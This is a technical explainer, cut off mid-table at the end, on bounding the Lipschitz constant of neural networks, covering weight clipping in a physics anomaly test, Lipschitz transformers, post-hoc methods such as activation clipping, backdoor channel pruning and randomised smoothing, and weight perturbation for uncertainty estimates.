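The method estimates the extra events from the reference sample. If t is much larger than chance would produce, the data contain something the Standard Model doesn't predict.

Without a limit on the weights, t can grow without bound even if the data contain nothing new. Suppose the network puts a narrow spike of height 5 on one observed event that lies in a gap between reference events. The sum rises by 5, the estimated number of extra events doesn't change, and t rises by 10. The network can repeat this for other events, and the spikes can be arbitrarily high.

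A limit on the slope prevents this. If the nearest reference event is 0.1 away and h has to return to 0 there, a K-Lipschitz network can't make a spike higher than 0.1K. It can still fit a real signal spread over a wider region, because that doesn't need a steep slope. The physicists therefore tune the network's smoothness through the clipping threshold. If the threshold is too high, the network fits random clumps in the data, and if it is too low, the network is too smooth to fit a real signal.

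*Covariant Contrastive Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Tong, Harris and Grosso, 2026) applies this method to simulated data from CMS, one of the collider's detectors. An encoder network first compresses each event from 57 numbers to 4. The test network h has two hidden layers of four sigmoid units and one output, which makes 45 weights and biases. If Wilks' theorem applied, t would follow a chi-squared distribution with 45 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 9.5. The theorem's conditions don't hold for this network, so Tong and colleagues adjusted the clipping threshold until t fitted that distribution.

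The researchers chose the clipping threshold so that t would follow a chi-squared distribution when the data contained no signal. They simulated 400 experiments without a signal, each with 10,000 data events and 52,000 reference events, and computed t for each one. The best threshold was 2.12 with the original encoder and 1.94 with a new encoder, on which errors in the measured jet energy have a simpler effect. Five standard tests of how well the 400 values matched the chi-squared distribution gave p-values between 0.71 and 0.96, so there was no sign of a mismatch. The p-values are high partly because the threshold was chosen to produce this match.

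At clipping threshold W, each 4 by 4 matrix in this network has a norm of at most 4W, the last matrix has a norm of at most 2W, and each sigmoid layer contributes a factor of 1/4. The product bound is therefore K ≤ 4W · 4W · 2W / 16 = 2W³, or about 19 at the higher threshold and 15 at the lower one. A threshold of 3 would allow 54. Clipping also limits the height of h to 5W, but at W = 2.12 that still allows the network to estimate that an event is 40,000 times as common as expected, so the limit on slope is probably the one that matters.

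A known distribution lets physicists convert a single value of t into a p-value. By convention, a discovery in particle physics needs a p-value of at most about 3 in 10 million, which is too small to estimate directly from 400 simulations. The simulations used for calibration show that the bulk of the distribution is right, but they are too few to check the far tail, where a discovery would fall.

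### Why ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant

For transformers, clipping or even normalising the weights isn't enough to guarantee a Lipschitz constant. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. In its attention layers, each token's new vector is a weighted average over all tokens:

output_i = Σ_j P_ij · v_j, where P_ij is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d).

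The query q, key k and value v are a token's vector multiplied by three different weight matrices, and d is the dimension of the query. Softmax makes the attention weights P_ij add up to 1 for each token i.

An example with three tokens shows the problem. Suppose the tokens are the numbers 0, R and −R, and the query, key and value matrices all equal 1. The first token's dot product with every token is 0, so it gives each a weight of 1/3 and its output is their average, 0. If the first token changes to a small number ε, its scores with the other two become εR and −εR, which shifts a weight of about εR/3 from −R to R. That shift changes the output by about 2εR²/3, and the token's own value adds about ε/3. The slope of the output at 0 is therefore (2R² + 1)/3, which grows without limit as R increases.

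Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih traced the problem to this kind of case in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020). When a token's vector is zero, its attention weights stay the same however far away the other tokens are. Their alternative, L2 attention, scores each pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key, so distant tokens get almost no weight. They proved that L2 attention has a finite global Lipschitz constant if queries and keys share a weight matrix, and that it may not have one otherwise. The table gives the slope at the first token in the example.

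| R | Slope with dot products | Slope with squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.0 |

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the lack of a global Lipschitz constant hardly matters in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded. But the constant on a bounded set can still be very large. Luo and colleagues list several bounds for attention on a ball of inputs. Among those that depend only on the ball and the weights, the tightest grows with the square of the radius and the square root of the number of tokens, so a radius 100 times larger can make the bound 10,000 times larger.

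### Ways to limit a weight matrix

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept the dot product and limited everything that goes into it. They first compared seven ways to control the norm of a weight matrix. The table shows what each does to a matrix with singular values 4, 3 and 1 when the limit is 2. The two kinds of decay have no set limit, so for them the table shows one step with a strength of 10%.

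| Method | Singular values afterwards | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 3.6, 2.7, 0.9 | shrinks everything by the same fraction |
| Spectral weight decay | 3.6, 3, 1 | shrinks only the largest |
| Spectral normalisation | 2, 1.5, 0.5 | rescales the whole matrix to the limit |
| Stiefel projection | 2, 2, 2 | pushes all values to the limit |
| Spectral hammer | 2, 3, 1 | sets only the largest to the limit |
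| Spectral hard cap | 2, 2, 1 | lowers every value above the limit |
| Spectral soft cap | close to 2, 2, 1 after many steps | lowers large values gradually |

Spectral capping limits the singular values of a weight matrix, much as weight clipping limits its entries. Computing the singular values at every step would be slow, so Newhouse and colleagues approximate the cap with polynomials of the weight matrix, which act on all its singular values at once. The spectral hammer, which lowers only the largest singular value, can fail because the second-largest may also be above the limit, as the table shows.

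The choice of optimiser mattered as much as the method. The newer optimiser Muon makes updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate, while AdamW, a standard optimiser, doesn't limit the spectral norm of its updates. With Muon, ordinary weight decay is enough to put a strict limit on the norm of each weight matrix. Suppose each step first shrinks the weights by a fraction λ and then adds an update of norm at most γ. The norm r can't grow once r(1 − λ) + γ = r, which gives r = γ/λ. With γ = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001, a matrix that starts with a norm below 10 can't exceed 10.

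Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* that the same is true of several other optimisers with weight decay. One is Lion, which moves every weight up or down by the same amount at each step. For Lion, the limit applies to individual weights. With steps of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.001 per step, every weight that starts between −0.1 and 0.1 stays there, as it would under weight clipping with c = 0.1.

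Newhouse and colleagues trained 1,600 small feedforward networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text. In both cases, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at a lower Lipschitz bound. Of the methods they used with Muon on CIFAR-10, only spectral normalisation and the two caps came within one percentage point of plain weight decay's accuracy.

They also compared two CIFAR-10 networks, both about 45% accurate. The one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. Fooling the first network took larger changes to the images, but that network was less confident on unaltered images.

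### Changes to the transformer

Limiting the weight matrices doesn't by itself give a transformer a finite Lipschitz constant, so Newhouse and colleagues changed its other parts too.

- **Attention scores.** They divide the dot products by d instead of √d. Attention is then 1-Lipschitz as long as no query, key or value has a root-mean-square entry above 1. They also divide its output by 3, because each token enters as a query, a key and a value.
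- **Residual connections.** The usual form, x + block(x), can double the constant at every step even if the block is 1-Lipschitz. Over the 24 connections in their largest model, that would allow a factor of 2²⁴, or about 17 million. They use (23/24) · x + (1/24) · block(x) instead, which keeps the constant at 1.
- **Normalisation.** They remove layer normalisation, which divides a vector by its size. Near zero, this makes the output extremely sensitive, since an input that changes from a tiny positive number to a tiny negative one can change the output from 1 to −1.
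- **Activation.** They use GELU divided by 1.1289, its steepest slope, so that its constant is 1.

To bound the whole model, they work through the layers in order. They first calculate how large the vectors inside the network could become, because the Lipschitz constant of attention depends on their size, and then combine the constants of all the blocks. Their formula for the feedforward blocks divides by 1.1289 one time too many, since the rescaled activation already has a constant of 1. For twelve blocks with weight norms of 1, this makes the bound about 6% too low, which doesn't affect the comparisons below.

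### What the bound costs in accuracy

On Shakespeare's text, the researchers detected no loss of performance from the bound. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of characters correctly. Its loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a published baseline that was larger and trained for longer. They warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned, and it also used a different optimiser.

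Bounding the weights greatly reduced accuracy on web text, measured as the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. The bounded transformers had 145 million parameters, and the baseline was a highly tuned model from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

| Model | Largest weight norm allowed | Lipschitz bound | Tokens of training | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
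| Unconstrained baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 3.810 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.582 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 |
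| Same changes, no limit on weights | none | none | 0.7 billion | training diverged | |

A model with a loss of 3.28 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. For the model with a bound of 10, it is as if it were choosing among 156. Matching the baseline took a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. A bound that large has no practical use, since it allows an imperceptible change in the input to change the output enormously.

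Most of those 264 orders of magnitude come from attention. With weight norms of 16, a feedforward block and its residual connection can multiply the Lipschitz constant by (23 + 16²)/24, or about 11.6, so twelve such blocks account for about 13 orders of magnitude. The Lipschitz constant of attention grows with the square of the size of its input vectors, and the largest possible size of those vectors also grows by a factor at each layer.

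The bound is probably far above the model's actual Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues didn't estimate that constant, but they recorded the largest activation in each network on a batch of 393,000 tokens. It was 160 in the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and 148,480 in the unconstrained baseline. The experiments therefore show that guaranteeing a small constant reduces accuracy when bounds are calculated this way, but not that an accurate language model must have a large Lipschitz constant.

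The bound also depends on the scale of the outputs. Dividing all of a model's final scores by 10 divides its Lipschitz constant by 10 without changing which token has the highest score. A bound of 10 is therefore meaningful only relative to the spread of scores the model needs for confident predictions.

Limiting the weights stabilised training even where the bound was useless. Large transformers normally need layer normalisation and similar measures to train stably, and the modified model diverged unless its weights were limited. Newhouse and colleagues point to a related case at a much larger scale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with MuonClip, an optimiser that directly constrains the query and key weights to keep attention scores from exploding.

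### What a Lipschitz transformer can represent

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) prove in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* that one family of transformers with a small Lipschitz constant can approximate every function that satisfies the same constraints. The low accuracy at a bound of 10 therefore does not necessarily mean that such transformers are too limited in principle.

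They build attention differently. The new value of a query x, given context tokens y₁ to y_n, is

x − η · Σ_j P_j · A y_j, with P_j proportional to exp(x · A y_j),

where A is a weight matrix and η is a step size. The sum is the gradient of a convex function of x, so the layer takes one step of gradient descent on that function. Its Jacobian with respect to x is the identity minus η times the covariance of the vectors A y_j under the weights P_j. No eigenvalue of that covariance is above M, the largest squared length of any A y_j. If η is at most 2/M, all the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x.

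In the example with tokens 0, 10 and −10, the slope of ordinary attention was about 67 because the variance of the tokens is 66.7. Here M is 100, so η can be at most 0.02. At η = 0.02, with the context held fixed, the slope is 1 − 0.02 · 66.7, or about −0.33.

Furuya and colleagues also allow the context to change, and measure the change by the Wasserstein-1 distance between the old and new sets of tokens, treated as distributions. Their theorem covers every single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and C-Lipschitz in the context, for any chosen C, on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any such function and any error above zero, some transformer in their family satisfies the same two limits and stays within that error of the function everywhere on the set. The result holds for any number of tokens.

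So this architecture doesn't prevent a model from learning a 1-Lipschitz function. The theorem doesn't cover steeper functions, and it doesn't give the size of the network or a way to train it. It also doesn't limit the norms of the input and output matrices. It covers only networks whose overall Lipschitz constants are small enough, so anyone who wants a guarantee still has to check the constant of the finished network.

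Choosing the step size η is also difficult, because its largest safe value depends on how large the vectors entering each layer can become, which Furuya and colleagues say is hard to estimate precisely. Their proof covers only models that output a single number, whereas a language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. The proof builds the approximation by taking the maximum and minimum of simpler functions, which requires ordering their outputs, and vectors have no natural order.

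## Can the sensitivity of an already trained network be capped?

Several methods make a finished network less sensitive without retraining it, but most either give no useful Lipschitz bound or change the network's answers. During training, a network can adjust its other weights to compensate for a limit, but a finished network can't, so any change to its weights or activations directly affects its outputs. Averaging the output over noisy copies of the input gives the strongest guarantee but reduces accuracy.

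| Method | What it limits | Effect on fit | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip each weight | size of each weight | unpredictable | during training |
| Rescale whole layers | spectral norm of each layer | outputs shrink by a constant factor | the effect follows from algebra |
| Clip singular values | spectral norm of each layer | changes only the steepest directions | during training |
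| Clip activations | height of the features | small loss at a well-chosen threshold | finished networks |
| Remove sensitive channels | the steepest channels | small loss | finished networks |
| Average over noisy inputs | slope of the averaged output | worse as the noise grows | mostly networks trained on noise |

### Clipping each weight

Clipping the entries of a trained matrix puts an upper limit on its spectral norm, just as it does during training. But clipping can still make a single matrix or a whole network steeper than it was before, because weights that cancelled each other may no longer do so.

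A network with one input x and four hidden ReLU units has incoming weights 4, 1, 1 and 1 and outgoing weights 1, −1, −1 and −1. For positive x, the output is 4x − 3x = x, and K is 1. Clipping the weights at 1 changes only the 4, and the output becomes x − 3x = −2x. The output now decreases as x grows, and K has doubled even though the product bound fell from 8.7 to 4.

The evidence on clipping individual weights comes from networks that were still being trained. Even when Elsayed, Lan and colleagues clipped a classifier's weights only once, between the two halves of its training data, they went on training it, so their result doesn't show what clipping does to a finished network.

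### Rescaling whole layers

Dividing a weight matrix by 2 halves its spectral norm. In a ReLU network without biases, it also halves every output, because ReLU(az) = a · ReLU(z) for any positive a and the factor therefore passes through all the later layers.

A classifier's labels stay the same, and so does its robustness. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the standard guarantee: the label can't change as long as the input moves by no more than

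margin / (K√2),

where the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. The √2 is there because the difference between two scores can change √2 times as fast as the whole vector of scores. If K is 4 and the margin is 2, the guaranteed distance is 2/(4√2), or about 0.35. Rescaling that lowers K to 2 also lowers the margin to 1, and 1/(2√2) is again 0.35. Every altered image that fooled the network before still fools it.

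Halving a network's outputs changes its confidence. With two classes, reducing the margin from 2 to 1 lowers the top class's probability from 88% to 73%. In a regression network, a prediction of 10 becomes 5, which ruins the fit. Multiplying the output by 2 repairs the fit but restores the old Lipschitz constant K.

If the network has biases, rescaling only the weights also distorts the function. For example, halving the weight in ReLU(x − 1) gives ReLU(x/2 − 1), which starts to rise at x = 2 instead of x = 1. Dividing each bias by the product of the factors for its own layer and all earlier layers avoids this, so the outputs again only shrink by a constant factor.

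A large margin guarantees little robustness if K is also large. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 around a CIFAR-10 photograph. It was 10.2 at the photograph and fell to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier's prediction was guaranteed not to change within a distance of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. That classifier was trained under its constraint, and rescaling the ResNet would not reproduce the result.

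The guarantee also requires that K not be too small. Stopping the power method early underestimates K and so overstates the guaranteed distance. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the spectral norm from above.

### Clipping only the largest singular values

Singular-value clipping lowers a matrix's singular values above a limit c to c and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is the closest matrix to the original with a spectral norm of at most c, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues approximated this clipping in their spectral hard cap.

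Unlike rescaling, clipping the singular values can improve the guarantee. Suppose a classifier's two scores are 4x₁ + x₂ and 4x₁ − x₂. The singular values are 5.66 and 1.41, and the margin is 2x₂ when x₂ is positive. Clipping at 1.41 changes the scores to x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which have the same margin. The classifier is no harder to fool than before, but at x₂ = 1 the guaranteed distance to the decision boundary rises from 0.25 to 1, which is the true distance.

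Clipping doesn't change the predicted class here because the steep direction doesn't affect the decision. If the scores are 4x₁ and x₂ instead, clipping at 1 turns them into x₁ and x₂. An input of (0.5, 1) then moves from the first class, with scores of 2 and 1, to the second, with scores of 0.5 and 1.

For an ordinary weight matrix, standard software computes the singular values directly. Convolutional layers are harder, because a layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 image corresponds to a matrix with about 4.3 billion entries. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, avoid building it. For a layer with m input channels, m output channels and k by k filters on an n by n image, their algorithm works as follows:

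1. Treat the image as if its edges wrapped around, so that every pixel has a full neighbourhood.
2. For each pair of input and output channels, pad the filter with zeros to n by n and take its Fourier transform, which gives one number for each of n² frequencies.
3. At each frequency, collect the numbers into an m by m matrix and compute its singular values. Together, these are exactly the singular values of the layer.
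4. Lower every singular value above c to c, and rebuild the matrices.
5. Invert the Fourier transform. The new filters may be as large as the image.
6. Set everything outside the original k by k window to zero.

The last step, restoring the filter's original width, can push the norm back above c. For example, on a ring of four pixels, a filter that adds each pixel to its neighbour has singular values 2, 1.41, 1.41 and 0. Clipping them at c = 1 gives a filter with four weights, 0.604, 0.604, −0.104 and −0.104. Dropping the last two weights restores the original width but raises the largest singular value to 1.21. A second round lowers it to 1.10, and further rounds bring it closer to 1. Sedghi and colleagues ran a single round every 100 training steps because the weights change little in between, but there is no reason to stop after one round on a finished network.

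Most image networks pad their edges with zeros instead of wrapping around, so the computed norms are only approximate for them. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, found that the error grows with the number of channels and the filter size. They also point out that a convolution can't have arbitrary singular values. For example, a 1 by 1 filter on a single channel multiplies every pixel by the same number, so all its singular values are equal and no method can lower only some of them.

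The paper's own algorithm, FastClip, finds the direction that the layer stretches most and adjusts the filter by gradient descent until the stretch in that direction is c. It then repeats this for the next direction whose stretch exceeds c. Because it changes only the filter's weights, the result is always a convolution with the original filter size.

The accuracy figures for both algorithms come from clipping during training. Sedghi and colleagues trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Its test error was 6.2% without clipping, 5.3% with clipping at 0.5, and 6.7% with clipping at 0.1. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each layer's norm limited to 1, and tested it on images altered by two standard attacks, PGD and CW.

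| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under PGD | Under CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 94.8% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Spectral normalisation | 94.8% | 23.5% | 16.7% |
| FastClip | 95.3% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Spectral normalisation, no batch normalisation | 88.8% | 35.2% | 48.5% |
| FastClip, no batch normalisation | 92.1% | 41.4% | 56.3% |

Batch normalisation undid much of the clipping, because its scaling factors grew as the limit on the convolutions fell. In a trained network these factors are fixed, so they can't grow. But they no longer match the outputs of the clipped layer, and recomputing them from data would restore some of the sensitivity.

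Sedghi and colleagues measured the singular values of a pretrained ResNet without clipping them, and found that most layers had at least 10,000 values of 1 or more. Clipping these values at 1 would probably change thousands of directions in each of those layers, with no further training to restore the network's fit to its data.

### Clipping activations

Clipping can also act on the values a network computes instead of its weights. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) noticed in *ReAct* that images unlike the training data often produce a few very large activations in the last hidden layer, which make the network overconfident. They replaced each activation h in that layer with the smaller of h and a threshold c.

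Clipping each activation to between 0 and c limits the size of the outputs, but it can increase their slope. No score can move further from its bias than c times the sum of its absolute weights, however far the input is from the data. For example, ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) has a K of 1. With its activations clipped at 6, it rises to 2 at x = 2, falls with slope −2 until x = 3, and stays at 0 after that. The output no longer grows without limit, but K has doubled.

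Sun and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. They gave it four sets of images from categories that ImageNet doesn't contain, and used a score based on the network's outputs to tell these from familiar images. They set c at a percentile of the activations on familiar data. The false positive rate in the table is the share of unfamiliar images classified as familiar when the cut-off accepts 95% of familiar ones.

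| Percentile | Threshold c | False positive rate | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping | none | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6% | 67.1% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.7% | 1.2% |

A moderate threshold removes the unusual activation peaks and hardly affects familiar images. A very low one removes the information that separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and detection becomes worse than with no clipping. Any loss of classification accuracy can be avoided, because the network can classify an image with its original activations once the detector has accepted it. The gain in detection also depends on the images. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the false positive rate fell from 55.7% to 20.4% on photographs of plants and animals, but only from 53.7%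 to 47.3% on textures.

Activation clipping can tighten a Lipschitz bound if the network trains with it. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues gave each ReLU unit an upper threshold learned during training. If a unit's pre-activation stays below zero or above the threshold everywhere near an input, its output is constant there, so its weights can be left out of the local bound. This removed more than 45% of the rows and columns of the weight matrices.

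### Removing the most sensitive channels

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network, usually by adding altered examples to its training data. The network works normally on most images but returns the attacker's chosen label when an image contains a trigger, such as a small patch. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a channel (the output of one filter) that reacts to a small trigger must be unusually sensitive to changes in its input.

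The method bounds each channel's Lipschitz constant by the norm of its own weights times the norms of all earlier layers. The earlier layers contribute the same factor to every channel in a layer, so the method only needs to compare the channels' own norms. It sets a channel to zero if its norm is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average. For example, if the average is 1, the standard deviation is 0.2 and u is 3, it removes every channel with a norm above 1.6. It needs no data and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

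Zheng and colleagues applied it to trained ResNet-18 networks with seven kinds of backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the attacks' average success rate fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, attack success fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. The best of four competing methods on CIFAR-10 reduced attack success to 4.3% and needed 500 clean images.

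Values of u from 3 to 4 worked for most architectures, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which failed on the others. The range of good thresholds was narrow for one attack, whose channels stood out less. An attacker might escape detection by keeping the backdoor's weights small. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure K for the whole network, so their results show that removing steep channels disables these backdoors, but don't establish that it makes the network smooth.

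### Averaging over noisy inputs

Randomised smoothing leaves the network alone and changes how people use it. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the outputs:

f̂(x) = E[f(x + ε)],

where each entry of ε has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The noise goes into the input, not the weights. If f always lies between 0 and 1, the averaged function f̂ has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ. This holds for any f, however deep or steep, even one that jumps.

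The proof starts from a formula for the gradient of the average, which Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, also use to attack smoothed networks:

∇f̂(x) = E[ε · f(x + ε)] / σ².

The slope in a direction u of length 1 is therefore E[(u · ε) · f(x + ε)] / σ². Since f lies between 0 and 1, this is at most E|u · ε| / σ². Because u · ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average absolute value is σ√(2/π), so the slope is at most √(2/π) / σ. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) contains the same argument.

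The bound is twice as large as necessary. The steepest case is when f equals 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, so only the positive half of u · ε contributes. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses this to derive a constant of 1/√(2π), about 0.40, for σ = 1. It also shows that the constant is smaller if f is itself Lipschitz, because f then can't jump from 0 to 1.

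Smoothing a jump from 0 to 1 at x = 0 with σ = 0.5 limits the steepest slope to 0.80, but it also changes the function's values near the jump. At x = 0.1, the smoothed value is 0.58 instead of 1.

For classifiers, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, let the network label each noisy copy and return the most common label. Let p_A be the share of votes for the winner and p_B the share for the runner-up. They proved that the label can't change within a distance of

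(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the distance is 0.64. No larger guarantee is possible from the vote shares alone. The formula follows from a Lipschitz bound too, since Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed vote share has a constant of at most 1/σ.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and whose label provably can't change within the given distance.

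| Noise level σ | Bound √(2/π)/σ | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 67% | 49% at distance 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 57% | 37% at distance 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 44% | 12% at distance 3 |

Without smoothing, the ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues tested was 75% accurate. Smoothing lowers accuracy mostly because the noise hides details that the network needs. Cohen and colleagues also trained their networks on noisy images, so these figures don't show what happens to an ordinary finished network. Salman and colleagues also altered the training images to fool the smoothed classifier, which raised certified accuracy at distance 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

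A network that has never seen noisy images usually classifies them badly. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) addresses this by placing a separately trained denoiser in front of the classifier, which stays unchanged. This gave much higher certified accuracy than smoothing the classifier directly, and came close to Cohen and colleagues' results when the denoiser's training could use the classifier's internals. It did less well without that access. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a later version whose denoiser is a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise.

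Varying the noise level from input to input could reduce the loss of accuracy, since some images tolerate more noise than others. The guarantee assumes one noise level for all inputs, but *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that it still holds if the level is constant within the guaranteed distance of the input.

The average can't be computed exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by running the network on many noisy copies of the input. The guarantee therefore holds only with high probability. For outputs between 0 and 1, the typical sampling error is at most 0.05 with 100 noisy copies and 0.005 with 10,000.

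The Lipschitz bound also depends on the outputs having a limited range. It is 100 times larger for outputs between 0 and 100 than for outputs between 0 and 1. If the outputs have no limit, smoothing may not reduce sensitivity at all. For example, smoothing f(x) = 10x gives 10x again, because the noise averages out. For the same reason, smoothing would do little to slow the steady drift of a ReLU regression network's output far from its training data.

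## Why are a trained network's weights randomly perturbed at test time?

A trained network returns an output for every input, whether or not the training data determined it. Randomly perturbing the weights produces variants of the network. If the variants fit the training data equally well but disagree at a new input, the data did not determine the output there. However, noise strong enough to cause disagreement far from the data usually damages the fit too. To limit this damage, researchers clip the noise, shape it by the curvature of the loss, draw it only from directions that leave the training predictions unchanged, or adjust the next layer afterward to restore the fit.

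### Many fits, different answers

Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, explain the idea by fitting a quadratic, which has three coefficients, to two data points. Suppose the curve is a + bx + cx² and the data are at x = 0 and x = 1. The function x² − x is 0 at both points, so adding any multiple of it to the curve leaves the fit unchanged. But x² − x equals 20 at x = 5, so two curves that agree on the data can differ there by any amount.

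Large networks often have more weights than training examples, which leaves them many directions like this one. The standard way to use these directions is a deep ensemble, several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The more the networks disagree on an input, the more uncertain the prediction is taken to be. This measure is mainly used to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data, so that a system can decline to answer or hand the case to a person.

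Randomly perturbing a trained network's weights produces many variants in much less time than training many networks. In *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026), training one ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs took 8,010 seconds, so training 50 would take more than four and a half days. Perturbing the one trained network into 50 variants added at most about 100 seconds. Perturbation saves only training time, because each variant still has to process every input.

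Researchers usually score detection by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. On image benchmarks, researchers report AUROC separately for "near" unfamiliar images, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones, which don't.

### Equal noise on every weight

The simplest method adds independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight. In the quadratic, the output then has a standard deviation of σ at x = 0, 1.7σ at x = 1 and 25.5σ at x = 5. Raising σ until the standard deviation is 10 at x = 5 makes it 0.7 at x = 1, because changing σ scales both by the same factor.

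Mehrtash, Abolmaesumi and colleagues (2020), in *PEP*, tried this on six image classifiers already trained on ImageNet, averaging the predictions of the variants. They chose σ on 5,000 images and tested on another 45,000. As σ rose from zero, the probability given to the correct labels increased to a peak and then fell steeply. The best σ, between 0.001 and 0.003, cut the classifiers' error rates by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points.

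Noise this small produces little useful disagreement. On CIFAR-10, Mehrtash and colleagues trained a small network whose error rate was 33.0% before perturbation and 32.9% after, while an ensemble of ten separately trained networks reached 22.9%. To test detection of unfamiliar inputs, they trained a network on only five of the ten classes and measured how much its predictions on those classes differed from its predictions on the other five. Perturbation raised this measure from 0.47 to 0.72. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by one fitted number and creates no disagreement, raised it to 0.71.

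Further training makes it possible to use larger noise. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) perturbs copies of a trained network and then trains each copy again. Test accuracy fell when the noise scale was 0.1 or less, because the copies tended to return to the original solution and the ensemble lost its diversity. Scales of 5 or more reduced accuracy only slightly, since the extra training repaired the damage. *Neural Thickets* (2026) instead aims to improve a pretrained model's answers. It draws many random perturbations, keeps the variants that perform best and combines their predictions. Neither method provides a random variant that keeps the trained network's fit without further training or selection.

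### Shaping the noise by curvature

The loss around a set of trained weights is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. If the curvature in a direction is h, a step of size ε raises the loss by about hε²/2. A step of 0.1 adds 0.5 when h = 100, but it takes a step of 10 to add as much when h = 0.01. Noise of the same size in every direction has to be small enough not to raise the loss much in the steepest one, so it hardly explores the flat ones.

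The Laplace approximation gives each direction noise with standard deviation 1/√h, which is 0.1 and 10 in this example. In the matrix form given in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), the perturbed weights follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights, and its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A common substitute for the Hessian is αI + JᵀJ, where J holds the derivative of every training output with respect to every weight, rather than every input, and α expresses how tightly the weights should stay near their trained values when the data don't constrain them.

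The table gives the standard deviation of the quadratic's output under four kinds of noise, assuming that every coefficient has a standard deviation of 1 before the data constrain it. The two Laplace rows also assume measurement errors of 0.1 in the data.

| Noise in the coefficients | At x = 0 (data) | At x = 1 (data) | At x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and independent | 1 | 1.7 | 25.5 |
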